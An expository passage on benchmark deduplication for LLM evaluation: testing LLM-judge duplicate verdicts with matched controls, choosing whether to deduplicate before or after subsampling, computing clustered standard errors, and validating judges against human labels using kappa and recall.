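Two completely unrelated items would normally do much better. Suppose 60% of the models solve each item and the results are independent. A model passes both with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and fails both with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the results agree 52% of the time by chance. For items with pass rates $p$ and $q$, the general formula is

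$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is below 50% only if most models pass one item and most fail the other. To reach 19%, one item would need a pass rate of about 89% and the other about 11%. Even the 38.5% at the start requires pass rates of about 74% and 26%.

The semantic search may have paired many easy problems with hard ones, and the filters may then have removed those pairs. In that case, the rising match rate shows that the filters keep pairs of similar difficulty, which may not be duplicates.

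The other possibility is that the program calculated something different from the "match rate" in the paper. Xu and colleagues define it as the average agreement in pass or fail results across models. If their program counted only the models that passed both items, unrelated items with a pass rate of 62% would score 38.5%, and unrelated items with a pass rate of about 84% would score 70.9%. Easier items alone could then explain the higher score. The paper doesn't give enough detail to rule this out, but anyone with the item-by-item results could check it in minutes.

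It is also hard to tell how much GPT-4 contributed. The profiler raised the match rate by 19.1 percentage points and GPT-4 raised it by another 13.3, but GPT-4 checked only pairs that the profiler had let through. The paper has no result for GPT-4 alone, which is what most people would want to use, since profiling makes no sense for history questions. The profiler could also reject pairs that are real duplicates. If two problems both ask for a sorted list but one has much longer lists in its test data, their running times will differ.

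### The missing control

The 52% baseline is too low to compare with SubLIME-MR's final match rate of 70.9%, because it assumes all models are equally able. Suppose half of the tested models are strong and pass 90% of the items, while the other half are weak and pass 30%. The average pass rate is still 60%, but two unrelated items now agree 82% of the time for the strong models and 58% for the weak ones, which averages out to 70%. Items with no redundancy could therefore produce almost exactly SubLIME-MR's figure.

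Differences in difficulty can have an even larger effect. In a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard items, where 90% of models solve each easy item and 10% solve each hard one, random pairs would agree 50% of the time. If a judge could not recognize duplicates but flagged only pairs of equal difficulty, those pairs would agree 82% of the time. GPT-4 compared the problems' complexity and edge cases, which are both closely related to difficulty.

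The experiment needed a comparison group. For each flagged pair, one could keep the HumanEval item and replace its partner with a random MBPP item that the same share of models solve but that the judge had not paired with it. If the flagged pairs match more often than these new pairs, equal difficulty and general ability can't explain the difference.

In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control without a judge. Their method links items whose embeddings are close and keeps the largest possible set of items with no links between them. They paired each discarded item with the nearest one they had kept and compared the results of 66 models on both. The control pairs had the same category and difficulty. The benchmarks were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH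 (advanced mathematics).

| Benchmark | Agreement between neighbours | Agreement between control pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The neighbours were no more alike than the controls, to within half a percentage point. Questions close together in the embedding space were likely to share a category and have somewhat similar difficulty, which explains all of the agreement. Without the last column, the 64.2% could easily have been mistaken for evidence of redundancy.

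Checking the rankings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. At the setting used for this comparison, Kjorvezir and colleagues removed 74–82% of the items, and the models' ranking still correlated with the original at about 0.97. But random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking slightly better on average, so a well-preserved ranking is weak evidence that the deleted items were redundant.

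A judge could still pass the same test. Kjorvezir and colleagues linked the closest 20% of all pairs, which is about 100,000 pairs for a benchmark of 1,000 items, and most of those can't be duplicates in any ordinary sense. A judge is meant to pick out the few that are. It is still an open question whether models treat judge-flagged pairs more alike than matched controls, but this would be easy to check for any benchmark with published item-by-item results.

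With few models, the test only works on averages over many pairs. Two unrelated items with a 52% chance of agreeing on any one model will agree on at least 14 of 19 models (74%) about 4.6% of the time. There are around 164,000 possible pairs between HumanEval and MBPP, so thousands of unrelated pairs would match this often by chance.

### Three partners for every problem

The number of flagged pairs also suggests that the definition of redundancy was loose. HumanEval has only 164 problems and MBPP about 1,000, according to *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* (2025). The 499 flagged pairs therefore average about three redundant partners per HumanEval problem.

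Strict duplicates can't easily produce that pattern. If three MBPP problems all have the same task as one HumanEval problem, they also have the same task as each other, so MBPP would have to contain many duplicates of its own. More likely, GPT-4 accepted matches between problems that share a skill. For example, a HumanEval problem about finding the largest number in a list might match MBPP problems about finding the largest of three numbers, the position of the largest number and the second-largest number. Such matches are close to the tank-and-pump variant of the pen question on the scale from exact copy to shared topic.

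With a definition this loose, we shouldn't expect a match rate near 100%, and 70.9% is a poor guide to how models would behave on pairs flagged by a stricter judge. A lot of data is also at stake, since the 499 pairs cover about half of MBPP if no problem appears in more than one pair.

### Why true duplicates don't always match

Models' answers vary from run to run, so even an item compared with itself can show well under 100% agreement. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for models that operate a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 answered the same questions four times. It passed 42 questions in every run, failed 40 in every run, and had mixed results on the other 118 (59%).

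These counts bound how often two runs agree. If a question has one pass and three fails, or the reverse, half of the pairs of runs agree. With two passes and two fails, only a third do. Two runs of the same benchmark therefore agree on between 61% and 71% of questions, no better than SubLIME-MR's figure for pairs of different questions. This is an extreme case, with one model and a difficult task involving tools. Results on simple Python problems are probably much more stable.

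Changing the wording adds more variation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, cited in the first section, found that a model chose at least two different answers across paraphrases of a single question in 15–30% of cases. Any two paraphrases would match on pass or fail more often than this suggests, because each question had several paraphrases and two different wrong answers both count as fails.

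For code, results also depend on the tests. HumanEval has about ten tests per problem and MBPP has three, so a program with a rare bug could pass MBPP's tests and fail HumanEval's, even if the two problems were worded identically.

A match rate therefore needs an upper reference point as well as a baseline. Running each item twice with the same models gives one. If $M_0$ is the match rate of the control pairs and $M_1$ that of items with themselves, then

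$$\frac{M - M_0}{M_1 - M_0}$$

is 0 if the flagged pairs are no more alike than the controls and 1 if they are as alike as an item and its own rerun. Suppose the controls match 65% of the time and reruns 85%. A match rate of 70.9% would then be about 0.3 on this scale, and one of 80% would be 0.75. Without $M_0$ and $M_1$, neither percentage has a clear meaning.

### The objection from MetaEval

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind EssenceBench, argue in *MetaEval* that disagreement between similar items can be valuable, although it has so far counted as a flaw in the pairing or as noise. They write that stronger and weaker models may respond differently to items that look redundant in content. Deleting items by content alone could then remove the ones that separate models best and keep less informative ones.

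In the pen example, nearly every model might solve the plainly worded original, while only the stronger ones solve the paraphrase, "Mia hands over a 20-euro note for four pens at 3 euros apiece." A judge would correctly label the two as the same question, but deleting the paraphrase would remove the only version that distinguishes between models.

The MetaEval paper makes this objection in its introduction, citing earlier work, but its experiments don't test pairs of similar questions. They do show that items differ a lot in how well they separate models. Wang, Wu and colleagues used results from 213 models on five benchmarks to estimate each item's discrimination, which is roughly how much more plausible the correct answer is to a model with the relevant knowledge than to one without it. The 20% of items with the highest discrimination ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, with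 an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the lowest 20% could be negative. It remains unknown whether two paraphrases often fall into different groups.

The objection is strongest when the aim is to compress the benchmark. If the subset has to reproduce the full benchmark's scores, an item with its own pattern of results carries information, however similar its text is to another item's. The objection is weaker when the aim is to repair the benchmark so that the same content doesn't count twice. Someone doing that can accept that a paraphrase is informative and still keep only one version, preferably the one that separates models better.

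It also matters whether the disagreement is stable, which reruns can show but a single match rate can't. The disagreement is noise if a different set of models fails the paraphrase in each run, but if the same weak models fail it every time, the wording is testing something real, perhaps careful reading.

A match rate also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. SubLIME-MR's 499 pairs and 19 models give 9,481 comparisons, of which 70.9% matched and about 2,760 disagreed. If every disagreement were a model failing the HumanEval problem and passing the MBPP one, the average pass rates of the two sides would differ by 29 percentage points, and the choice of which item to delete would have a large effect on scores. If the disagreements were evenly split between the two directions, the match rate would be the same but the average pass rates would be identical.

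Psychologists who design tests have a better tool, Yen's Q3, for finding items that share something specific. A statistical model predicts each result from the test-taker's general ability and the properties of the item, such as its difficulty. The residual is the actual result minus the prediction, and Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two items. Unrelated items should have a Q3 near zero, even if strong models pass both and weak models fail both. Q3 therefore has much of the matched control built in.

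*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an adjusted Q3 for several benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, about 1% of item pairs were above the common threshold of 0.20, and 0.2% were above 0.30. On the word problems of GSM8K, only 0.2% exceeded 0.20. The paper attributes the high values to shared templates or topics but doesn't check the item texts to confirm this. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, 1% of pairs is about 5,000, which would make a reasonable shortlist for a judge.

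Q3 needs many more models than the 19 SubLIME-MR had, because with 19 models the random error in a single correlation is about 0.24, which is larger than the threshold.

Any of these results can also go out of date. If newer models solve 95% of the items in both benchmarks, two unrelated items will agree at least 90% of the time, and almost any list of flagged pairs will seem to pass the test. Agreement on the matched controls rises by about the same amount, so both it and the match rate have to be recalculated whenever the tested models change.

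## Removing duplicates before or after the subset is drawn

Someone who wants a small benchmark without repeats can run the judge on the full benchmark and then draw a subset, or draw the subset first and run the judge only on that. Judging only the subset looks like far less work, since MMLU's 14,042 items form 98,581,861 pairs, while a subset of 140 forms 9,730, about a ten-thousandth as many.

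No published experiment seems to have compared the two orders with a language model as judge. SubLIME-MR ran the judge first and left out repeats while drawing its subsets. The comparison therefore has to rest on arithmetic and on results from filters that remove similar items without a judge.

### What judging afterwards saves and misses

Judging after the subset is drawn saves much less work than the pair counts suggest, because a shortlist of five neighbours per item cuts the full benchmark to at most 70,210 candidate pairs, about seven times the number of pairs in the subset. Verdicts on the full benchmark can also be reused for every later subset, whereas judging afterwards requires new verdicts for each one. If the judge checks every pair in each subset, judging the full benchmark takes fewer verdicts in total from the eighth subset on. If it checks only a shortlist of at most 700 pairs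 per subset, judging afterwards takes fewer for about the first hundred subsets.

But a judge that sees only the subset can't know about the versions outside it. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are versions of one question, and someone draws 100 items at random. The chance that none of the ten ends up in the subset is

$$\binom{990}{100}\Big/\binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.35$$

and the chance of exactly one is

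$$10\binom{990}{99}\Big/\binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.39$$

Two or more appear only 26% of the time, so in about three subsets out of four the judge has nothing to remove.

If a benchmark of 1,000 items contains ten versions of one question, a random 10% subset will include an average of one version of that question, compared with 0.1 for any other question, so the repeated question has ten times the weight. Removing surplus versions after the subset is drawn lowers this only to about 6.5 times, because the repeated question still appears in 65% of subsets and any other question in 10%. Even a perfect judge can't do better if it sees only the subset. Removing the nine surplus versions before the draw gives all 991 remaining items the same chance of selection.

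The extra weight is not a problem when the aim is compression, where the subset is used to estimate the full benchmark's score, because that score also counts the question ten times. A plain random subset is therefore right on average, and deleting versions of the question from it makes the estimate slightly worse. When the aim is to repair the benchmark, the tenfold weight is the fault that needs fixing, and running the judge after the subset is drawn leaves most of it in place.

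Removing duplicates after the draw also shrinks the subset by an unpredictable amount. In an extreme case, if a benchmark of 1,000 items consists of 100 questions in ten versions each, a random subset of 100 items contains about 65 different questions, and a perfect judge deletes the other 35 or so. Drawing replacements restores the size, but in a benchmark that mixes repeated and unique questions, the repeated ones are still more likely to end up in the subset.

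A compromise is to draw the subset first and then compare each drawn item with its neighbours in the full benchmark. For 140 items and 20 neighbours each, that takes at most 2,800 verdicts. The verdicts give the number of versions $m$ of each drawn question, as long as no group of duplicates is too large for the neighbour search to cover. A question with ten versions has ten times as many chances of selection, and weighting each drawn item by $1/m$ cancels that advantage. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Its main drawback, as Ling and colleagues note, is that uneven weights make the estimate noisier.

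### When an item stands for a cluster

Late removal does more damage in methods that don't count all chosen items equally. Ling and colleagues describe several that sort items into clusters, by text, by required skill or by earlier models' results, and choose a representative from each. The representative's result then counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. Here is a small example for one model:

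| Representative | Items in its cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Pass |
| B | 300 | Fail |
| C | 200 | Pass |
| D | 100 | Fail |

The estimated score is 60%. Suppose the judge flags A and C as duplicates. If a program deletes C and rescales the other weights, the estimate drops to 400/800, or 50%. If it deletes A instead, the estimate drops to 200/600, or 33%, although the model's answers haven't changed.

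Adding the deleted item's weight to its duplicate's brings the estimate back to 60%. This works only if models get the same result on both items, and they may not. If the method formed its clusters from earlier results, A and C are in different clusters because models' results on them differed.

Other methods fit a formula that converts the subset's score into an estimate of the full score. Deleting an item afterwards changes the subset's score, so the formula needs refitting. Removing duplicates before choosing the items is simpler for both kinds of method.

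### Filters that work without a judge

EssenceBench removes duplicates before drawing the subset. Wang and colleagues first apply their two thresholds, then search the remaining items with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random subsets of a fixed size, recombines and mutates the best ones, and keeps those that best predict the models' scores on the full benchmark.

Wang and colleagues write that their filter always keeps the earlier item of a redundant pair, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. It compares each item with all earlier ones, including those already deleted, so in the garden example it would keep only the question about area.

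The team ran the method on GSM8K with and without the filter. The filter lowered the prediction error, but the benefit faded as the subsets grew. The test applied both thresholds together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the text threshold, which is the part a judge would replace.

Wang and colleagues used looser thresholds for MMLU but don't give their values. The looser filter could be one reason EssenceBench improved so little on MetaBench, an earlier method, at the smallest subset size of 50 items. EssenceBench's error on MMLU was 2.41 percentage points, against 2.43 for MetaBench. On GSM8K, the errors were 2.77 and 3.53.

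An older paper, *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024), combined a similarity filter with two others. The first section described this method, SMART, as a borderline case between compression and repair. One of the other two filters removes most of the questions that seven leading open models all answer correctly with high confidence. The other removes questions that all seven answer correctly and confidently when shown only the answer options, which suggests that the questions were in their training data.

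The similarity filter embeds each question with its options and groups questions that are closer than a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each benchmark, at the first peak in the distribution of distances. The filter then deletes a random half of each group. A group of ten paraphrases shrinks to five, so the question still counts five times as much as a unique one. An earlier step reduces only exact copies to a single item, and these made up 1.2% of MMLU.

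SMART cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000 and ARC, a set of school science questions, from 3,530 to 1,097. Among 29 models, about 99% of pairs kept their order on MMLU and 98% on ARC. These results are weak evidence about removing duplicates, because the similarity filter removed only 3.3% of MMLU and 12.6% of ARC, while the filter for easy questions removed 35.0% and 64.4%. Gupta and colleagues don't report rankings for the similarity filter alone. They checked 100 of the questions that filter removed and found 93 "genuinely similar", 5 borderline and 2 not similar, but similar questions can still have different answers.

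Later filters have mostly built on SMART's selection for difficulty rather than its removal of duplicates. Ling and colleagues group SMART with newer methods that keep difficult or discriminating items. They also recommend that developers of new benchmarks remove redundant questions before release, when there are no old scores to reproduce.

The similarity filter with the most thorough test is the maximum independent set method, which keeps the largest possible set of unlinked items. Kjorvezir and colleagues published it in June 2026. The team tried 2,558 combinations of benchmark, embedding model, distance measure, threshold and algorithm, and recommended one that links the closest 20% of pairs. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size from each benchmark and compared the results for 66 models. (IFEval tests whether models follow instructions.)

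| Benchmark | Items kept | Rank correlation, filter | Rank correlation, random | Score error in points, filter | Score error in points, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The random subsets' slight advantage in preserving the ranking appeared on two of the four benchmarks, and their score errors were much smaller on all four. Across all 2,558 combinations of settings, the typical filtered subset preserved the ranking less well than about 84% of random subsets of the same size.

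The filter is worse at preserving scores because it changes what the benchmark covers. On MMLU-Pro, the combined share of maths and physics fell from 24.3% to 12.8%, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. On the three benchmarks with category labels, the filtered subsets were spread more evenly over the categories than at least 92% of random ones, although the method never used the labels. This is an advantage for someone who thinks the benchmark had too much maths, even though it makes the old score harder to reproduce.

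The same algorithm could use a judge's verdicts as links. With the garden questions, it would keep the one about area and the one about perimeter, and delete the one about both. It would also delete far fewer items, because a judge with a strict definition would link only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

Some methods reduce repetition but barely change how much repeated questions count toward the score. In *Less Is More*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted a test's 109,043 questions about telecommunications standards into 100 clusters, using embeddings from a model they had trained on the subject, and kept 10% of each cluster. A question with many versions also keeps about a tenth of them, so its share of the score stays roughly the same.

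Song and colleagues report that five models' accuracies changed by less than 2% of their value with the new method, and by up to 8.9% with a baseline they describe in places as random sampling. The baseline can't have been an ordinary random sample. A random sample of about 10,900 questions would have a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) under 0.5 percentage points, but the baseline's largest error was 6.4 points. An ordinary random sample would probably have done better than the new method too, since the new method was off by more than a point for two of the five models.

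### Keeping every version

Another option is to delete nothing and let the versions of a question share its weight, as in Berriaud's proposal for clones. If the judge has sorted the items into $G$ groups, where a unique question is a group of one, the score is the average of the group averages:

$$\bar{s}_w = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i \in g} s_i$$

where $m_g$ is the number of items in group $g$ and $s_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the ten-item benchmark with four versions of the pen question, this gives model A 43% and model B 71%, the same as deleting three versions.

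Weighting and deletion give different scores when a model answers versions of the same question inconsistently. If A fails one of the four versions, it scores 39% under weighting. Under deletion it scores either 43% or 29%, depending on which version is kept. The judge's mistakes also do less damage under weighting. If the judge wrongly matches two unrelated questions, each counts half, whereas deletion would remove one entirely. However, weighting still requires every model to answer every item.

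Repeated questions also make a score look more precise than it is. The usual standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which treats the items as independent draws from a larger pool of possible questions. Ten versions of one question aren't ten independent draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such cases:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g^2}, \qquad D_g = \sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})$$

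Here $\bar{s}$ is the unweighted mean over all items, and $D_g$ is the sum of the signed deviations from $\bar{s}$ in group $g$. If the model passes every version of a question or fails every version, the deviations have the same sign and their sum is large in magnitude. If it passes some and fails others, they partly cancel. When results on versions of the same question are no more alike than results on unrelated questions, the formula gives roughly the usual standard error.

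This formula is for scores that count every item equally. If each group counts as one question, the standard error is the standard deviation of the $G$ group averages divided by $\sqrt{G}$.

For planning, a shortcut from survey statistics is enough. The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a score. For groups of equal size $m$, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 1 if a model always passes all versions of a question or fails them all, and 0 if versions are no more alike than other items. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, and dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

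As an example, take 1,000 items that consist of 100 questions in ten versions each, and a model that scores 60%:

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 137 | ±8.2 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 | ±9.6 points |

Keeping one version of each question would leave 100 items and a margin of ±9.6 points whatever $\rho$ is. Including the other 900 items means running ten times as many, and it narrows the margin by only 1.4 points if $\rho$ is 0.7. The margin narrows by 3.8 points if $\rho$ is 0.3, which may be worth the extra computation.

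Real benchmarks cover most of this range. MGSM has 250 school-level maths problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one for Anthropic's models. This implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28. Although the ten versions of each problem differ only in language, together they were as informative as nearly three independent problems.

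Changing the numbers in a problem made less difference. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each word problem from a template, and found a $\rho$ of about 0.74 for a small maths model. Part of the difference from MGSM may arise because Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem, which removes much of the run-to-run noise. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, $\rho$ was about 0.90. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was as informative as about 130 independent questions. It could not distinguish between three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

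In Qiu's experiment, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. For a fixed number of items, it's therefore much better to draw one version each of many questions than many versions of a few. That requires knowing which items are versions of the same question before drawing the subset.

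Using the average group size for $m$ can badly understate the design effect when groups differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in calling this substitute reasonable, but duplicates in a benchmark are usually a few large groups among many unique questions. In a benchmark with 800 unique questions and ten groups of 20 duplicates, the average group size is 1.23, which gives a design effect of 1.16 if $\rho$ is 0.7. The correct substitute is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of items, which is 4.8 here and gives a design effect of 3.66. Miller's formula avoids the problem because it uses the actual groups.

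*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python library that computes margins of error by resampling whole groups instead of single items. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu tried it on draws from ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the full score only 85% of the time, and for coding tasks from two software projects, only 53% of the time. Intervals made by widening the usual one with a $\rho$ from earlier results contained the full score at least 93% of the time. When a judge finds scattered duplicates in a large benchmark, there are normally hundreds of groups, so few users will run into this problem.

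Comparisons between models need the same correction, applied to the difference between two models' results on each item. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. When questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Treating questions from the same subject as related raised that number to six. This shows that grouping can change which rankings are worth reporting, but it doesn't estimate the effect of duplicates, because subjects are much looser groups.

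### Choosing among the options

Whether to remove duplicates before or after drawing the subset depends mainly on whether the aim is still to estimate the old score and how often people will reuse the result. Neither consideration applies to exact copies, because a program can find them without a judge and there is no reason to run them twice.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The subset should reproduce the old score and is for a single comparison | Draw it at random and skip the judge |
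| The subset should reproduce the old score and many people will reuse it | Judge the full benchmark once, draw groups at random, use one version from each and weight it by the size of its group |
| Repeats distort the old score, and the budget covers the full shortlist | Judge first, keep one version of each question, then draw |
| Repeats distort the old score, but the full shortlist is too expensive | Draw first, judge each drawn item against its neighbours in the full benchmark, and weight it by $1/m$ |
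| Every model will run the full benchmark anyway | Keep all the near-duplicates, count each group as one question and report standard errors based on the groups |

In the third case, judging only the pairs inside the subset is still useful as a final check, because a subset of 140 questions is small enough for the judge to compare every pair, including any that the neighbour search missed.

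## Checking the judge against people

Deleting questions, splitting weight among them and computing margins of error by group all rely on the judge's verdicts, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs and decide whether those verdicts are right. The tested models' results aren't enough to tell, because models don't always get the same results on true duplicates and often get the same results on unrelated questions.

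### Labelling the pairs

The annotators who read the pairs need a written definition of a duplicate, because the judge's precision and recall depend on which pairs they count as duplicates, as the pen example showed.

TrGLUE, a collection of Turkish language tests, includes one that asks whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (Altinok, 2025) gives unusually clear rules for deciding. Two sentences are paraphrases if they make the same main claim, even if one adds a harmless detail. They aren't if a number, date, name or degree of certainty differs, so a sentence saying a ministry appointed 500 teachers doesn't match one saying it appointed 600. In doubtful cases, annotators ask whether one sentence could replace the other in a news story without changing the main claim. If they are still unsure, they label the pair as different.

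For benchmark items, the equivalent test could be whether swapping one for the other would change what the benchmark measures. Treating doubtful pairs as different also makes sense here, since a wrong deletion loses data. This rule makes duplicates look slightly rarer than they are.

Another part of TrGLUE consists of duplicate questions from Turkish question-and-answer and opinion sites. Two models helped select pairs for labelling, but Altinok hid the models' labels from the annotators, who might otherwise have leaned towards them. The annotators labelled about 35,000 pairs on which the models were uncertain or disagreed, plus about 5,000 on which a model was confident. Without the second group, mistakes that a model makes confidently would go unnoticed. Two people labelled each of these pairs separately, and an expert settled the disagreements. The other nine-tenths of the roughly 369,000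 pairs kept automatic labels.

It makes sense to compare the annotators with each other before looking at the judge's verdicts. If two careful people often disagree, the definition is unclear or the task is hard, and a low score for the judge may not be due to a flaw in the judge. The comparison has to use the labels the annotators gave before discussing them, because after discussion everyone agrees.

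### Why 96% agreement can be a poor result

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 candidate pairs and found 50 duplicates. The judge flags 40 pairs, of which 25 are duplicates.

| | People: duplicate | People: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Judge: not flagged | 25 | 935 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 960 of the 1,000 pairs, or 96%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 95%, because they marked only 50 pairs as duplicates. The judge flagged 40 pairs, of which 25 were duplicates, so its precision is 62.5%. It missed the other 25 duplicates, which stay in the benchmark, so its recall is 50%.

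Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of saying "duplicate":

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, the judge flags 4% of pairs and the people label 5% as duplicates. By chance, both would label $0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.2\%$ of pairs as duplicates and $0.96 \times 0.95 = 91.2\%$ as different, so $p_e$ is 0.914. Kappa is therefore $(0.96 - 0.914)/(1 - 0.914) \approx 0.53$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

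Kappa still depends on how common duplicates are. If only 1% of the pairs were duplicates, the same judge with the same error rates would see its kappa drop to about 0.32. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and it is better to publish the whole table of judge and human verdicts.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which uses judges to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions, reports a case where raw agreement is misleading. One of its tests covers writing errors in student exams. These errors are so rare that always answering "no error" was right 93% of the time. GPT-5 was right only 87% of the time, but its kappa was 0.30, compared with 0 for always answering "no error". An older tool called SAQUET also reached 93%, with a kappa of 0.48. Raw agreement would rank GPT-5 last of the three and tie SAQUET with always answering "no error".

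Large gaps between raw agreement and kappa can have other causes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human experts on MT-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers or call a tie, which means judging quality rather than duplication. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was just 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

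Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, accounts for only a small part of it. With three equally common labels, two raters agree by chance a third of the time, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and a judge never answered "tie", its 85% agreement on the others would be 68% overall, with a kappa of about 0.47, which is close to what most of the judges got. The same gap can appear with duplicates if annotators may answer "unsure" and only one of the two figures includes those pairs.

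In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, so a good record on one task doesn't show that a judge is suitable for another. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it ran (a reliability of 0.992), yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions in about 69% of its comparisons, so repeating a judge's runs can't replace checking its verdicts against human labels.

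### The pairs the judge rejected

In the example, people labelled all 1,000 pairs. Labelling only the 40 flagged pairs would have been much quicker and would have given the right precision, but it could not have measured recall, because all the missed duplicates are among the other 960. Similarly, the human review in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covered only the differences that most of the judges had rated as material, so it could correct false alarms but not find material differences that most of the judges had missed. The five judges agreed well (Fleiss's kappa was 0.78 in one of the two settings), but they may miss the same differences.

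Another design needs fewer labels: people label all 40 flagged pairs and a random 40 of the rest. The flagged pairs include 25 duplicates, and the random sample contains one on average. Without weighting, the estimated recall is 25/26, or 96%, even though the judge misses about half of the duplicates. Each unflagged pair in the sample represents 24 pairs, so the duplicate found there should count as 24. The weighted estimate is 25/(25 + 24), or 51%.

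Weighting makes the recall estimate right on average but not precise. If annotators label 100 of the 960 unflagged pairs, each represents 9.6 pairs, and they can expect to find two or three duplicates. Estimated recall would be 72% if they found one and 34% if they found five. Either result is plausible, and there is a 6% chance that they find none and conclude that the judge misses nothing. Sampling more heavily from the most similar unflagged pairs usually helps, since most of the misses are probably there, as long as the weights reflect the heavier sampling.

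Other duplicates never reach the judge because the embedding search didn't shortlist them. A random sample is very unlikely to find these. With a shortlist of five neighbours per item, MMLU has about 98.5 million pairs outside the shortlist. If 1,000 of them were duplicates, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would have about a 1% chance of including one.

It works better to take 100 items and label each one against its sixth to fifteenth nearest neighbours. This also gives 1,000 pairs, but they are much more likely to include duplicates, and if any turn up, the shortlist is too short. Another option is to rewrite 100 items in new words, add them to the benchmark, and count how many the search shortlists and how many the judge flags. This probably overestimates how many real duplicates would be caught, because deliberate rewrites tend to stay closer to the original than questions that two people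 wrote independently.

### What published checks have found

Of the judges discussed in this section, only the one from Spiesberger and colleagues was used to find duplicate tasks. Their 190 labels cover both the Python exercises and the competitive-programming problems. They describe the result as "general consistency and correctness", but report that the judge sometimes misclassified competitive-programming problems in which the training task was only part of the test task, and sometimes missed real duplicates. The judge was given only the most similar pairs, so the check doesn't cover duplicates among less similar pairs.

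The 190 labels are spread over two benchmarks and several relationship types, so each group is small. The judge's 30.4% miss rate for partial overlaps, given in the first section, could come from as few as 23 pairs, of which it missed 7. In that case, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from 16% to 51%.

Two of the BenchMarker tests are close to recognising duplicates. In the first, a model sees only the answer options and guesses the question, and a judge then decides whether the guess means the same as the real question. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 judges with human labels on 271 questions. Kappa ranged from 0 for the smallest Llama model to 0.61 for GPT-5, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet just behind at 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.43, while the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Lite reached 0.51, so it is worth testing a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one. Newer models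 may well do better. The annotators counted two questions as matching if they tested the same concepts, which is a loose definition for deciding what to delete.

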